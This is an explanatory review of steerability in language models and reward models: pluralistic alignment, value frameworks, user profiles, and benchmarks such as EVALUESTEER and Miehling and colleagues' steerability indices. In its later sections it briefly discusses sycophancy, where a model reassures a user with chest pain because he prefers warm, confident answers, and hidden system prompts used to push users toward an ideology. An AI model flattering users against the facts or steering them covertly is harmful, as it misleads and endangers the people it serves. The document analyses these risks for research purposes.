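# Steerability of language models and reward models: what it means and how it is measured

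## What steerability means and which models it applies to

Steerability is how well a model's outputs or choices change to match the values, preferences or goals that someone states. The word applies to language models, which write text, and to reward models, which score or rank text as a stand-in for human preference.

Suppose a user who values tradition and likes short, warm answers asks a chatbot, "Do you consider family important?" A steerable language model that has a description of this user, called a user profile, would write something like, "Very much so. Family is where most of us learn to love and be loved, and those ties are worth looking after." Given the profile of a secular-minded user who wants detail, the same model should write several paragraphs on how the role of family differs between people and societies. The question comes from a test of reward models in *EVALUESTEER*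 (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

A reward model gets the question, the profile and two answers. One is the short, warm answer above, and the other is four paragraphs in a neutral tone, concluding that many people live well with few family ties. A steerable reward model should score the first answer higher for the traditional user and the second higher for the secular user who wants detail. Its preference has to change with the user, because a reward model that always favours short, warm, traditional answers would choose correctly for the first user by luck.

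### Language models, reward models and training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then post-train it to be a helpful assistant. Its default behaviour is what it writes after post-training when it is given no profile or steering instruction.

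Developers usually change the default with a system prompt, which is text they place before the conversation, separate from what the user types. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) used system prompts that open with "You abide by the following principles" and then list statements, including one about keeping organized and clean. The profile of the traditional user would also go in the system prompt.

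A system prompt has to overcome behaviour the model learned in post-training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. In the paper's tests, Qwen-2.5-14B, a model from 2024, still got 91% of a set of maths problems right when the prompt told it to answer as a weak student. When the researchers amplified the effect of the system prompt, its score fell to 11%, compared with 75.5% when it played a strong student. Some of that fall is probably general damage to the model's abilities, since the strong student got worse too, but most of it seems to be behaviour the model could already produce that an ordinary prompt failed to bring out.

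Reward models come in two forms. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes how developers make one of them, the trained reward model. They take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on many records, each containing a prompt, a response that people preferred and a response that they rejected. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. The wider the gap between two responses' scores, the higher the model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring response.

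An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a general language model prompted to decide which of two responses is better by given criteria. Ghate and colleagues call both forms reward models, which makes sense here because both can do the same job, but they differ in how easily they adapt. Rewriting a judge's prompt changes its criteria, whereas Hong and colleagues point out that an ordinary trained reward model is fixed once its training ends. Such a model can still read a profile added to its input, but its training may not have taught it to use one.

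Reward models are mostly used to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses to many prompts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. At this stage, people's preferences affect the language model only through these scores.

This is how a reward model that ignores the user can pull a language model toward one average taste. Imagine that 70 of 100 annotators like long answers and 30 like short ones. A reward model with no information about who is asking can only learn that long answers usually win, so it scores them higher. Training against that score favours long answers for everyone, including the 30. What began as a 70–30 split among people can end up close to 100–0 in the model's behaviour. (Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far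 from the starting model, which softens the effect.)

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, trace the problem to the assumption in preference-based training that a model should fit the "average" human preference, which treats disagreement between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) raises the same worry about organizations, because a model trained on pooled preferences may encode a consensus value system that differs from a particular organization's own.

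### From whose opinions to which kind of pluralism

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) was an early and influential test of these worries, and it introduced a way to score steerability. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now far out of date, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States. They first asked the questions with no added context and compared each model's distribution of answers with the public's. None matched it well, and the more recent models, which developers had tuned on human feedback, did worse. One of these, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even on contentious topics where people with the same politics disagree.

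The researchers then tested whether a model could match a group when the prompt described that group, and they called this ability steerability. They tried 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish respondents. The prompt presented each group as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a line of biography, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved modestly closer to the group, but they still matched the groups they had matched poorly by default less well than others.

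Sorensen and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they compared models before and after alignment training. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, the distance between the model's answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero means identical. Most of their other comparisons also showed an increase. These results are consistent with the averaging explanation but don't prove it, because the models had also gone through other kinds of fine-tuning and neither study isolates the reward model's contribution.

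Sorensen and colleagues proposed three kinds of pluralism, or ways a model could serve people who disagree, as alternatives to fitting the average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

- An Overton pluralistic model lays out the whole range of reasonable positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
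- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it follows that priority and explains its answer in those terms.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, its answers over many runs should divide in about the same way.

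These goals can conflict. A balanced survey of positions is no use to someone who asked for help arguing one of them, and a model that always answers from the limited-mobility perspective does not reproduce the city's 50–30–20 split. Each goal also has its own risks. Overton pluralism can produce false balance, and distributional pluralism repeats a harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity. With steerable pluralism, someone must decide which perspectives are acceptable targets, and steering toward a broad label such as a nationality can produce stereotypes.

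The definition requires faithfulness because of the stereotype problem. A model can react strongly to the words "traditional user" and still produce a caricature that few traditional people would recognize, so a change in the output is weak evidence by itself. *Whose Alignment?* applies a stricter standard by asking whether the model has adopted an organization's policy or only mimics its results. In one of the domains it studied, models reached similar accuracy in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the policy, a difference that a test of the answers alone would have missed.

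Research has concentrated on two of the three goals, distributional and steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they pursue and the population they use as a reference, counting some papers more than once. Of the 38 entries, 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton. Their criteria were strict, so these counts may not represent the field well.

### Instruction following, alignment, personalization and activation steering

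Steerability is hardest to distinguish from instruction following. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) treats instruction following as the most basic form of steerability, and role-play, personalization and keeping to a community's norms as further forms. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates the two more sharply. Tests of instruction following often give a pass or a fail on a limited set of instruction types, whereas a steering request has a degree ("slightly more formal") and implies that everything the user did not mention should stay the same. If a model makes a text more formal as asked but also doubles its length, it has followed the instruction but steered badly, because the user did not ask for a longer text.

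Alignment, in the broad sense, is about whether a system acts on human intentions and values. Miehling and colleagues note that much of the field uses "steering" and "aligning" interchangeably, but they use "steerability" to mean how far a model can be moved along a given dimension. When groups disagree, as Democrats and Republicans do on guns, no single default can match both, but a steerable model can match each when asked, as Santurkar and colleagues observe. A good fit with one group is therefore little evidence of steerability. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that more steerability could deepen polarization and create echo chambers, and Sorensen and colleagues want models to be steerable only within an acceptable range.

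Personalization means fitting a system's responses to one person. Unlike steerability, it usually involves finding out what the person wants. *VISTA* (2026), for instance, estimates a user's values from a few survey answers, then uses the estimate to steer a model. If the result disappoints the user, the estimate may have been wrong, or the model may have failed to follow a correct estimate. Only the second is a failure of steerability. The literature does not always distinguish personalization from steerability, although the large survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, gives personalization, pluralism and steerability a section each.

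Activation steering causes the most confusion because it is a method with nearly the same name as the property, steerability. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as formality, and shift the activations in that direction as the model generates text. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

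In research on activation steering, "steerability" often means how well pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction works. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses the word this way and looks for signs that a steering direction will be effective. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also uses it this way, and tested three small models on 150 concepts. As the push got stronger, fewer outputs changed too little and more changed too much, so success peaked at an intermediate strength. These results don't show whether the same model would respond to a user who states a preference in a prompt.

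A single experiment can still examine both the property and the method. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests how far models shift on 32 values, mainly using prompts but also using activation methods. Which works better seems to depend on the case. Miehling and colleagues describe activation steering as generally more effective than prompting, while *VISTA* cites a 2026 result in which prompting did better for personality traits. A steerability score therefore applies to a model paired with a particular steering method, and is weak evidence of how steerable the same model is with a different method.

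### Four things that researchers measure

Even with the method fixed, papers that report steerability measure four different things.

Miehling and colleagues measure steerability as movement from a model's default behavior. They record the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about a trait, add steering statements to the system prompt, and measure how far the answers shift. For the user who asked about family, this means checking whether adding the profile makes the model's answers more traditional.

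Chang and colleagues set a target for attributes of a text, such as its length and reading difficulty, and measure how far the model's version is from that target. An answer can become warmer, as the user wanted, and still be far from the target because it is three times too long. The opinion test by Santurkar and colleagues also measures distance from a target, in this case a group's distribution of answers.

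Researchers usually measure a reward model's steerability by whether it chooses the correct response. Ghate and colleagues count how often a reward model picks the response that fits the profile. The reward model doesn't write responses in this test, so a high score does not show that any language model could have written the fitting one.

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people can get a model to produce what they want. Participants see something a model has already produced and try to get the same model to produce it again, and other people rate how close they came. The result depends partly on how well participants word their requests, whereas in the other three kinds of test, researchers write the request or build it from a template.

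The four can give different results for the same model. If a model's default answers already suit the traditional user, the profile changes little, so movement is close to zero even though the distance from the request is small. Vafa and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a model that can produce only one output. It is perfectly steerable by their measure, since every user gets the best output it can produce, but not steerable at all by the measure of Miehling and colleagues.

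## Choosing which values and styles a model should follow

Every test of steerability needs a target, meaning the values, style or text attributes that the model should match. A target like "traditional values and short, warm answers" leaves a lot open, since someone can pray every day and still support legal abortion. Researchers also have to decide whether to give the model the target as a position on a scale, a few sentences about the user, or a record of what the user liked before. A model may follow one of these well and another badly, so its score depends on the form of the target as well as its content.

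A target can also specify how strongly a response should express a value. *VALUEFLOW* gives each target an intensity and defines a model as steerable if its response expresses the value at close to that intensity. This requires a reliable measure of intensity. When the researchers had several language models rate texts directly, from −10 for strong opposition to a value to 10 for strong support, the ratings differed in sign between models for 48% of the texts. With a method that ranks texts against each other, the figure was still 29%.

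### The World Values Survey and the Inglehart–Welzel map

Researchers often take value targets from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in almost 100 countries about topics such as religion, family and politics since 1981. A test user drawn from this survey has a combination of views that a real person reported, while a persona made up by a language model may not.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers, reduces ten survey indicators to two scores per person. A country's position on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

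The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Its indicators are the importance of God, respect for authority, national pride, views on abortion, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Its indicators are happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign petitions, views on homosexuality, and whether people put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression and quality of life.

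According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the horizontal axis measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. By that description, a strong sense of duty to family is closer to "survival" than to "traditional", so the everyday meaning of "traditional" is a poor guide to what the vertical axis measures.

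Ghate and colleagues chose the map partly because its two axes explain 70–75% of the variation between countries' average scores on the ten indicators. That figure doesn't apply to differences between individual people, and steerability tests usually concern a single user.

Their own data show one way in which individuals differ from the country-level picture. The two axes of the map are related among the roughly 94,000 respondents they sorted into its quadrants, although they described the axes as independent. The traditional and survival quadrant held 41.0% of respondents, and the secular and self-expression quadrant held 29.0%. If the axes were unrelated, those shares would be only about 31% and 19%, given how many people were on each side of each axis. A user who is both traditional and self-expressive therefore represents a fairly small group (12.8% of respondents), even if a test gives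 that quadrant a large share of its users.

Researchers have also long disputed whether the axes measure the same thing everywhere. According to a seminar presentation by the Laboratory for Comparative Social Research (LCSR, 2015), Alemán and Woods found that the two-axis model fits the data poorly and that the indicators aren't related to each other in the same way across countries. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that patterns among countries exist in their own right, so a measure can be valid for countries without being coherent for individuals. This is a reasonable defence of using the map to describe countries, but it gives little support for using a quadrant to describe one user.

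The map's makers and its users also disagree about whether one corner is better than another. The World Values Survey describes the general movement toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression". *Measuring the Machine* (2026), by contrast, says the axes describe variation, not progress. A steerability test requires something like the second view, because it counts a model that follows its user as equally correct whichever quadrant the user is in.

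Some of what the map leaves out matters for steering:

- *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the map ignores variation within countries, that some countries have old data or none, and that one quadrant can put quite different cultures together, such as the Confucian and Orthodox European zones.
- Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the survey omits many culturally specific values, including Indigenous world views.
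- The answers are getting old. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models against the survey's most recent wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. A model that reflected how a country has changed since then would lose points.

### Schwartz's ten basic values

The other common source of targets is a theory of what motivates individuals. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three universal needs: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate social interaction, and the need of groups to survive.

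| Group | Values and the goal of each |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action. Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge. |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability. Conformity: restraint of impulses that might upset others or violate norms. Tradition: commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion. |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards. Power: status and control over people and resources. |
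| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to. Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature. |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself. |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives, so pursuing tradition is compatible with pursuing conformity. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when seeking novelty undermines old customs. He reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. To check for missing values, local researchers in 18 countries added items that mattered in their own culture, and the additions fitted the existing ten values. Schwartz accepts that no test can settle whether the list is complete.

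The circle affects how to interpret a steering result. Suppose a prompt asks a model to express more tradition, and its answers also become less adventurous. In a test of text attributes such as length, a change in something the user didn't mention counts as a side effect. But becoming less adventurous may be part of valuing tradition, since stimulation is on the opposite side of the circle. A fall in benevolence would be more likely to be a side effect, because benevolence is close to tradition on the circle.

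Schwartz distinguishes values from attitudes, which concern specific issues, so his values are more abstract than most survey answers. He illustrates the link between values and attitudes with responses from more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to tradition and conformity tended to agree less, and people who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism tended to agree more. These are correlations across a population, but many people who value tradition would agree with the statement. A model given only "values tradition" has to guess the user's position, and will probably guess the stereotypical one.

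Survey statements have the opposite limitation, because they give a person's positions but often not which values the person would sacrifice for others. Two users may both say that God and family are very important, and still react differently when a son leaves the church. Knowing how each user ranks tradition against benevolence would help predict their reactions, whereas ten more statements about religion might not. Researchers can use both kinds of target, and *VALUEFLOW* adds more, including a theory of moral foundations such as fairness, and lists of duties and rights.

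### Five ways to describe a user

A test also needs some way to tell the model who the user is. The options include demographic labels, statements of the user's values, written summaries, past choices and example answers. Here is one invented user described in three of these ways:

- Labels: "Woman, 67, Poland, Catholic, widowed, retired nurse."
- Value statements: "God is very important in my life. Adult children have a duty to care for their parents. I like short, warm answers."
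- Past choices: "On care for elderly parents, she preferred an answer about how to choose a good nursing home to one urging families to keep parents at home. On raising grandchildren, she preferred the answer that praised close involvement."

Now she asks whether her brother should move their mother into a care home. A model might assume from the labels that she opposes the move because she is Catholic and Polish. Her value statements are better evidence for the same guess. But her past choices suggest that she is open to professional care, perhaps because she was a nurse.

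A written summary of those choices might be "puts family duty first but accepts professional help". An example answer would be a reply she wrote or particularly liked, and it can convey a tone she would struggle to describe. The model then has to infer which features of the example she cares about.

Wu and Bodhwani rank labels, past choices and inferred summaries by the kind of evidence they offer. Labels identify whom a description is about but don't show what any individual believes. Past choices are direct evidence of preference, but only among the options people saw. An inferred summary may predict choices well without matching any value the person holds.

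### How well each description predicts judgments

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison. The researchers used datasets in which each person had answered many questions, such as whether a comment was toxic or which political opinion they held. For each person, a language model read some of the answers and wrote a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, then predicted the person's other answers. The researchers trained separate versions of this second model that received either the profile, demographic information, the past answers themselves, or nothing about the person, and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

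They measured how much each description helped with

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

where $Y$ is the judgment, $X$ the item and $R$ the description of the person. $H$ is the model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judgment the person actually made. If a model gives the right judgment a probability of 0.5 without a description and 0.7 with one, its loss falls from about 0.69 to 0.36, so the description was worth about 0.34 on that item. This measure gives credit for better probabilities even when the model's top guess stays the same.

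Past judgments helped most on the four large datasets. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, kept more than 70% of the useful information in those judgments. Demographics generally added little, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were so informative that demographics helped more than the profiles. Combining profiles and demographics generally worked best.

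The researchers also sorted people into groups with similar profiles. On the toxicity data, two groups kept 60% of the useful information and differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language. When the researchers used four groups, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them. On the political survey, the groups largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, even though the model had no demographic information. Labels therefore seem useful when they are close to what people disagree about, and much less useful otherwise.

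These results call for caution for two reasons. In one of the four large datasets, on moral judgments, the researchers treated individual values, rights and duties as raters, so only the other three provide evidence about people. Profiles also have an advantage over labels that is unrelated to format, because they came from each person's own judgments on similar items. A user who writes three sentences about her values from scratch may give the model much less information.

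Other studies also find that labels are weak, though they provide less evidence about the alternatives. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), GPT-4o was given only demographic information and scored 60.3% at predicting individuals' value choices in an easier version of the task and 40.7% in a finer-grained one. *ExpertIVS* (2026) gave models detailed narratives of individuals' values, and removing demographics lowered average accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. In part of that evaluation, the simulated person retook the full survey questionnaire, so the high accuracy is probably partly due to how much of the questionnaire the narratives cover. *VALUEFLOW* found that value profiles helped Phi-4 predict how survey respondents answered. For religion, one of the respondent characteristics tested, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4%.

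The results are much less encouraging for preferences between chatbot answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted with the AI responses they chose. Their stated priorities among broad qualities matched the overall pattern of their choices but revealed little about how much weight they gave to length. Their concrete requests revealed more about this. Adding information about the person improved predictions of which response they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of what people prefer in general improved them by 1.11 points. Demographic information made predictions worse.

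These findings can be reconciled. People disagree a great deal when they rate political opinions or offensive comments, so knowing who is answering helps, but when they compare two chatbot answers, their choice may depend largely on which answer is better by standards that most of them share. The participants also had a median of only six conversations each, which is little evidence of an individual's taste. For someone designing a test, this suggests asking users about length directly rather than inferring their preference from a general statement such as "I value thoroughness". It also suggests checking whether the description predicts the user's choices at all before concluding that a model failed to follow it.

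A user can read and correct a written summary, which is hard to do with a list of 200 past choices. Sorensen and colleagues note that a profile is a guess about someone's values, and that people may not want those values exposed. They suggest letting people write their own profiles or edit inferred ones. Ghate and colleagues similarly want real systems to get explicit permission and let users inspect or delete what is stored about them. An edited profile may predict past behaviour less well but still be the better target, because it states how the person wants the model to treat them.

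### Where style changes what an answer says

Most profiles list values and style separately. An answer can side with a user who has traditional values but be four times longer than she wanted, or it can be short and warm, as she wanted, but take the opposite side. If researchers vary values and style independently, they can see which of them a model responded to.

Ghate and colleagues do this with four pairs of styles: long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. A language model rewrote each answer in the contrasting styles. It was told to keep the meaning exactly the same, but other parts of the instructions made that nearly impossible. For the confident version, the model had to present arguments as "established facts rather than mere opinions" and add words such as "definitely". For example, "Growing up with religion may help some children feel that they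 belong" might become "Growing up with religion definitely gives children a sense of belonging", which is a broader claim and probably a false one.

Length has a similar problem. The long versions averaged 218 words and the short ones 49, and the instructions for the long versions asked for extra examples, background and implications, most of which would not fit in 49 words. The long versions also had longer sentences, and the researchers' formula for reading difficulty includes sentence length, so length and reading difficulty overlap as well.

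Warmth is difficult partly because it is hard to measure. The researchers checked it with VADER, a tool that scores how positive a text's wording is from −1 to 1. Warm answers averaged 0.971 and cold ones 0.701, so even the cold answers were quite positive. But warmth doesn't require positive wording, since a doctor can give bad news warmly. If a model produces warmth by sounding positive, its warm reply to someone with a bad business plan may leave out the plan's flaws.

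Human reviewers judged 98.6% of the items sampled from the benchmark valid, on criteria that included faithfulness to the intended value and style. A rewrite could meet those criteria and still make a stronger claim than the original. Listing and comparing the factual claims in each version would catch most such cases. Without this check, a preference for the "confident" answer could reflect either its tone or a belief that the stronger claim is true.

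### Should a model follow every target?

Some tests of personality steering include traits such as psychopathy. A model that refuses to adopt the trait doesn't move toward it, so it gets the same low score as a model that tried and failed. Refusing is a fault only if the model should have complied, which can't be determined from the score. Evaluators should at least report refusals separately, and *VALUEFLOW* examines refusals alongside its steering results.

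One argument for wide user control is that a model's defaults aren't neutral. Ghate and colleagues found that reward models given no user profile leaned toward secular answers, so a religious user whose model doesn't adapt is left with somebody else's values. Sorensen and colleagues argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by the group they were born into, because people can choose their values to some extent but can't choose their country of birth. Even steering a model toward psychopathy has legitimate uses. A novelist may need a convincing villain, and a prison may want to train staff with a simulated manipulative inmate.

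This argument is strongest when the result mainly affects the user. It doesn't justify helping someone write a manipulative message to an elderly relative, because the relative has the most at stake but didn't choose the model's target behavior. Someone other than the user may also be steering the model. Ghate and colleagues warn that better steerability would make it easier to push users toward an ideological position. A company could do this through a system prompt that its users never see.

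The case for limits also applies to requests made without malice. Consider a user who likes warm, confident answers and believes that his chest pain is just stress. The response that best fits his profile would reassure him, which could be fatal. This is the danger of sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. A test that defines the correct answer as the one the user prefers can't distinguish sycophancy from good steering. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking only about matters of value, but a model trained to score well on such a test may learn to give users the answers they prefer on medical questions too.

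Defenders of user control can reply that someone has to draw the limits, and that a developer who dislikes an opinion may be tempted to call it an error. They can also argue that most of these harms come from factual errors, so a rule about facts would be enough and users could still choose the values. An example from Sorensen and colleagues fits this division. When asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, their model put 92% on "moral" for a profile that emphasized individual liberty and 94% on "immoral" for one that put the collective good first. Both are recognizable moral positions, but the two answers should still agree on how well the vaccine works.

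This seems right for most cases, but the division isn't always clear. One of the World Values Survey statements that Ghate and colleagues mention is "Immigrants increase crime rates." It appears among a person's values, but it is a factual claim whose truth varies by country and type of crime. If a user agrees with it, a model that follows the user's profile may give an inaccurate answer. Anyone who builds a test from survey data should separate such claims from statements about what matters to the person, or at least report separate scores for them.

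### What developers let users adjust

The largest developers have written rules on these questions. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a small set of fixed prohibitions and a much larger set of defaults that businesses and, to a somewhat lesser extent, users can change. A user can ask for swearing or harsh feedback. Users can also tell the model to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if they show no signs of being at risk. The constitution says Claude should not sincerely assert even a white lie, but it doesn't count a persuasive essay or role-play that the user requested as lying.

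OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by authority. Some of OpenAI's own rules override everything else, developers' instructions generally come before users', and context alone can override the guidelines at the lowest level. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. The Model Spec is stricter about sycophancy. It says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user.

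Under both sets of rules, length and tone are easy to adjust, and a user can ask for the best case for a traditional view. The family question from *EVALUESTEER* is more awkward because the answer that fits the traditional user begins by agreeing with her as if the view were the model's own. Her profile describes what she values, but it doesn't ask the model to play someone who shares those values. A model that follows its developer's honesty rules might reasonably explain why family matters so much to many people without claiming to share the belief. An evaluator who expects agreement would rate that answer as poor steerability, even though the user might be happy with it.

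## Measuring how far a prompt moves a model from its default

A model's default answers may already suit a user, so Miehling and colleagues compare its answers with and without steering statements in the prompt. They released their benchmark in November 2024 and published the final version in April 2025. It measures movement along one trait at a time, and its scores depend heavily on the model's default behavior.

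### From yes-or-no answers to a profile of the model

The benchmark takes its statements from an Anthropic dataset that covers 133 traits, from agreeableness to belief in utilitarianism. Each trait has 500 statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. For example, "Risks are exciting" expresses risk-seeking, and "I prefer to avoid risks as much as possible" expresses its opposite. Another model gave each label a confidence score.

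Miehling and colleagues kept the 70 traits that had at least 300 statements in each direction with a confidence of 0.85 or more, then cut these to 32 to save computing time. For each trait and direction, they reserved 100 statements for steering and 200 for questions, so no model has to answer a question about a statement in its own prompt. A test then has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a trait, a direction and a number of statements, *k*, which they call the steering budget.
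2. They list *k* statements in the system prompt as principles the model abides by.
3. They show the model a statement from the reserved questions and ask whether it is something the model would say.
4. They compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" and record the likelier answer.

Answering "yes" to a statement that expresses the trait, or "no" to one that expresses its opposite, counts toward the trait. Half the statements are of each kind, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.5. This keeps a tendency to agree from being mistaken for a strong trait, but a score of 0.5 can come from either a balanced model or one that answers regardless of content.

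The fourth step discards some information. If steering cuts the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%, the recorded answer stays the same, but a fall from 55% to 45% flips it. Bhattarai and Alhanai's measure for activation steering keeps this information. It defines steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the average gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers as steering strength increases. The gap can keep growing after the model already answers "yes" every time, but a straight line describes it poorly if it levels off.

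Miehling and colleagues convert the recorded answers into a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each value is for the model's tendency to answer in line with the trait. If 25 of 50 answers favour the trait, the curve is a hump centred on 0.5, and more answers would make it narrower. The calculation also accounts for the confidence of the labels.

The 32 distributions make up the model's evaluation profile, which, unlike a user profile, describes the model. Without steering, Meta's Llama-3-8B averaged 0.98 for agreeableness, 0.71 for extraversion and 0.27 for psychopathy. Near the middle of the scale, the standard deviations are about 0.07, roughly what 50 yes-or-no answers would give, so a small shift on a single trait may be noise.

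### The two steerability indices

Miehling and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far steering moved the model. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand on a ruler from 0 to 1, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. If the whole pile moves from 0.70 to 0.85, the distance is 0.15.

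There is one index for steering up, toward the trait, and one for steering down, toward its opposite:

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p,\,p_{\max}) - W(p_k^+,\,p_{\max})}{W(p_{\max},\,p_{\min})} \qquad \gamma_k^- = \frac{W(p,\,p_{\min}) - W(p_k^-,\,p_{\min})}{W(p_{\max},\,p_{\min})}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $p$ is the default distribution. $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ are the distributions after steering up or down with $k$ statements, and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the distributions that would result if every answer favoured the trait or opposed it. The top of each fraction is how much closer steering brought the model to the extreme, and the bottom is the length of the whole scale. An index can be negative because a prompt sometimes moves a model the wrong way.

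To simplify the calculation, suppose each distribution is a single point, with the model's default at 0.70 and the extremes at 0 and 1.

- Steering up takes the model to 0.85. Its distance from 1 falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so the upward index is 0.15.
- Steering down takes it to 0.50. Its distance from 0 falls from 0.70 to 0.50, so the downward index is 0.20.

This model is more steerable downward according to the indices, but more steerable upward as a share of the room available in each direction. It moved up by half of the 0.30 above its default and down by 29% of the 0.70 below it.

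Miehling and colleagues divide the model's movement by the whole scale rather than by the distance left in the direction of steering, so no prompt could give this model an upward index above 0.30. Their description of the index as movement relative to how far the model could have gone is therefore a little misleading.

Dividing by the available room instead can exaggerate small changes. If the default is 0.98, a move to 0.99 uses half the room, even though the change is too small to distinguish from noise. It seems best to report the default and steered positions along with whichever score is used, so that readers can calculate both scores.

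### How the original six models moved

Miehling and colleagues tested two small models each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, all now out of date. With one statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had an average index of 0.22 for upward steering and 0.56 for downward steering. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had 0.10 and 0.31, and IBM's Granite-7B had 0.05 and 0.16. Granite-13B was nearly even, at 0.12 and 0.15. They concluded that models tend to be easier to steer down than up, and that some resist upward steering altogether on some traits.

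Much of this asymmetry probably comes from the defaults. Llama-3-8B's average default over the 32 traits was about 0.75, which leaves three times as much room below as above. Many are traits that developers want an assistant to have, such as agreeableness (0.98) and interest in science (0.99). If the dataset had listed "disagreeableness" instead of agreeableness, the same behaviour would have counted as easier to steer up.

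The two political traits, conservative and liberal, allow a rough check. The table shows averages across both traits, using one steering statement. The last two columns divide each index by the largest possible shift from the model's default.

| Model | Default | Index up | Index down | Room used, up | Room used, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 80% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 67% | 67% |
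| Granite-7B | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 22% | 23% |
| Granite-13B | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 31% | 10% |

Three of the four models have a downward index around three times the upward one, but none of the four used a noticeably larger share of the room below its default than of the room above. These shares are ratios of averages over only two traits, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but they give little support to the idea that the models were harder to move up than down.

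Plotting an index against the steering budget gives a steerability curve. Indices generally rise with more statements, and the curves of more advanced models rise higher and flatten sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models can infer what the user wants from fewer examples, which makes further statements redundant. They may be right, but a curve also flattens when the model has moved nearly as far as it can. When steered upward, Llama-3-8B seems to have moved most of the possible distance after the first statement, so its upward curves would have flattened early however well it understood the request.

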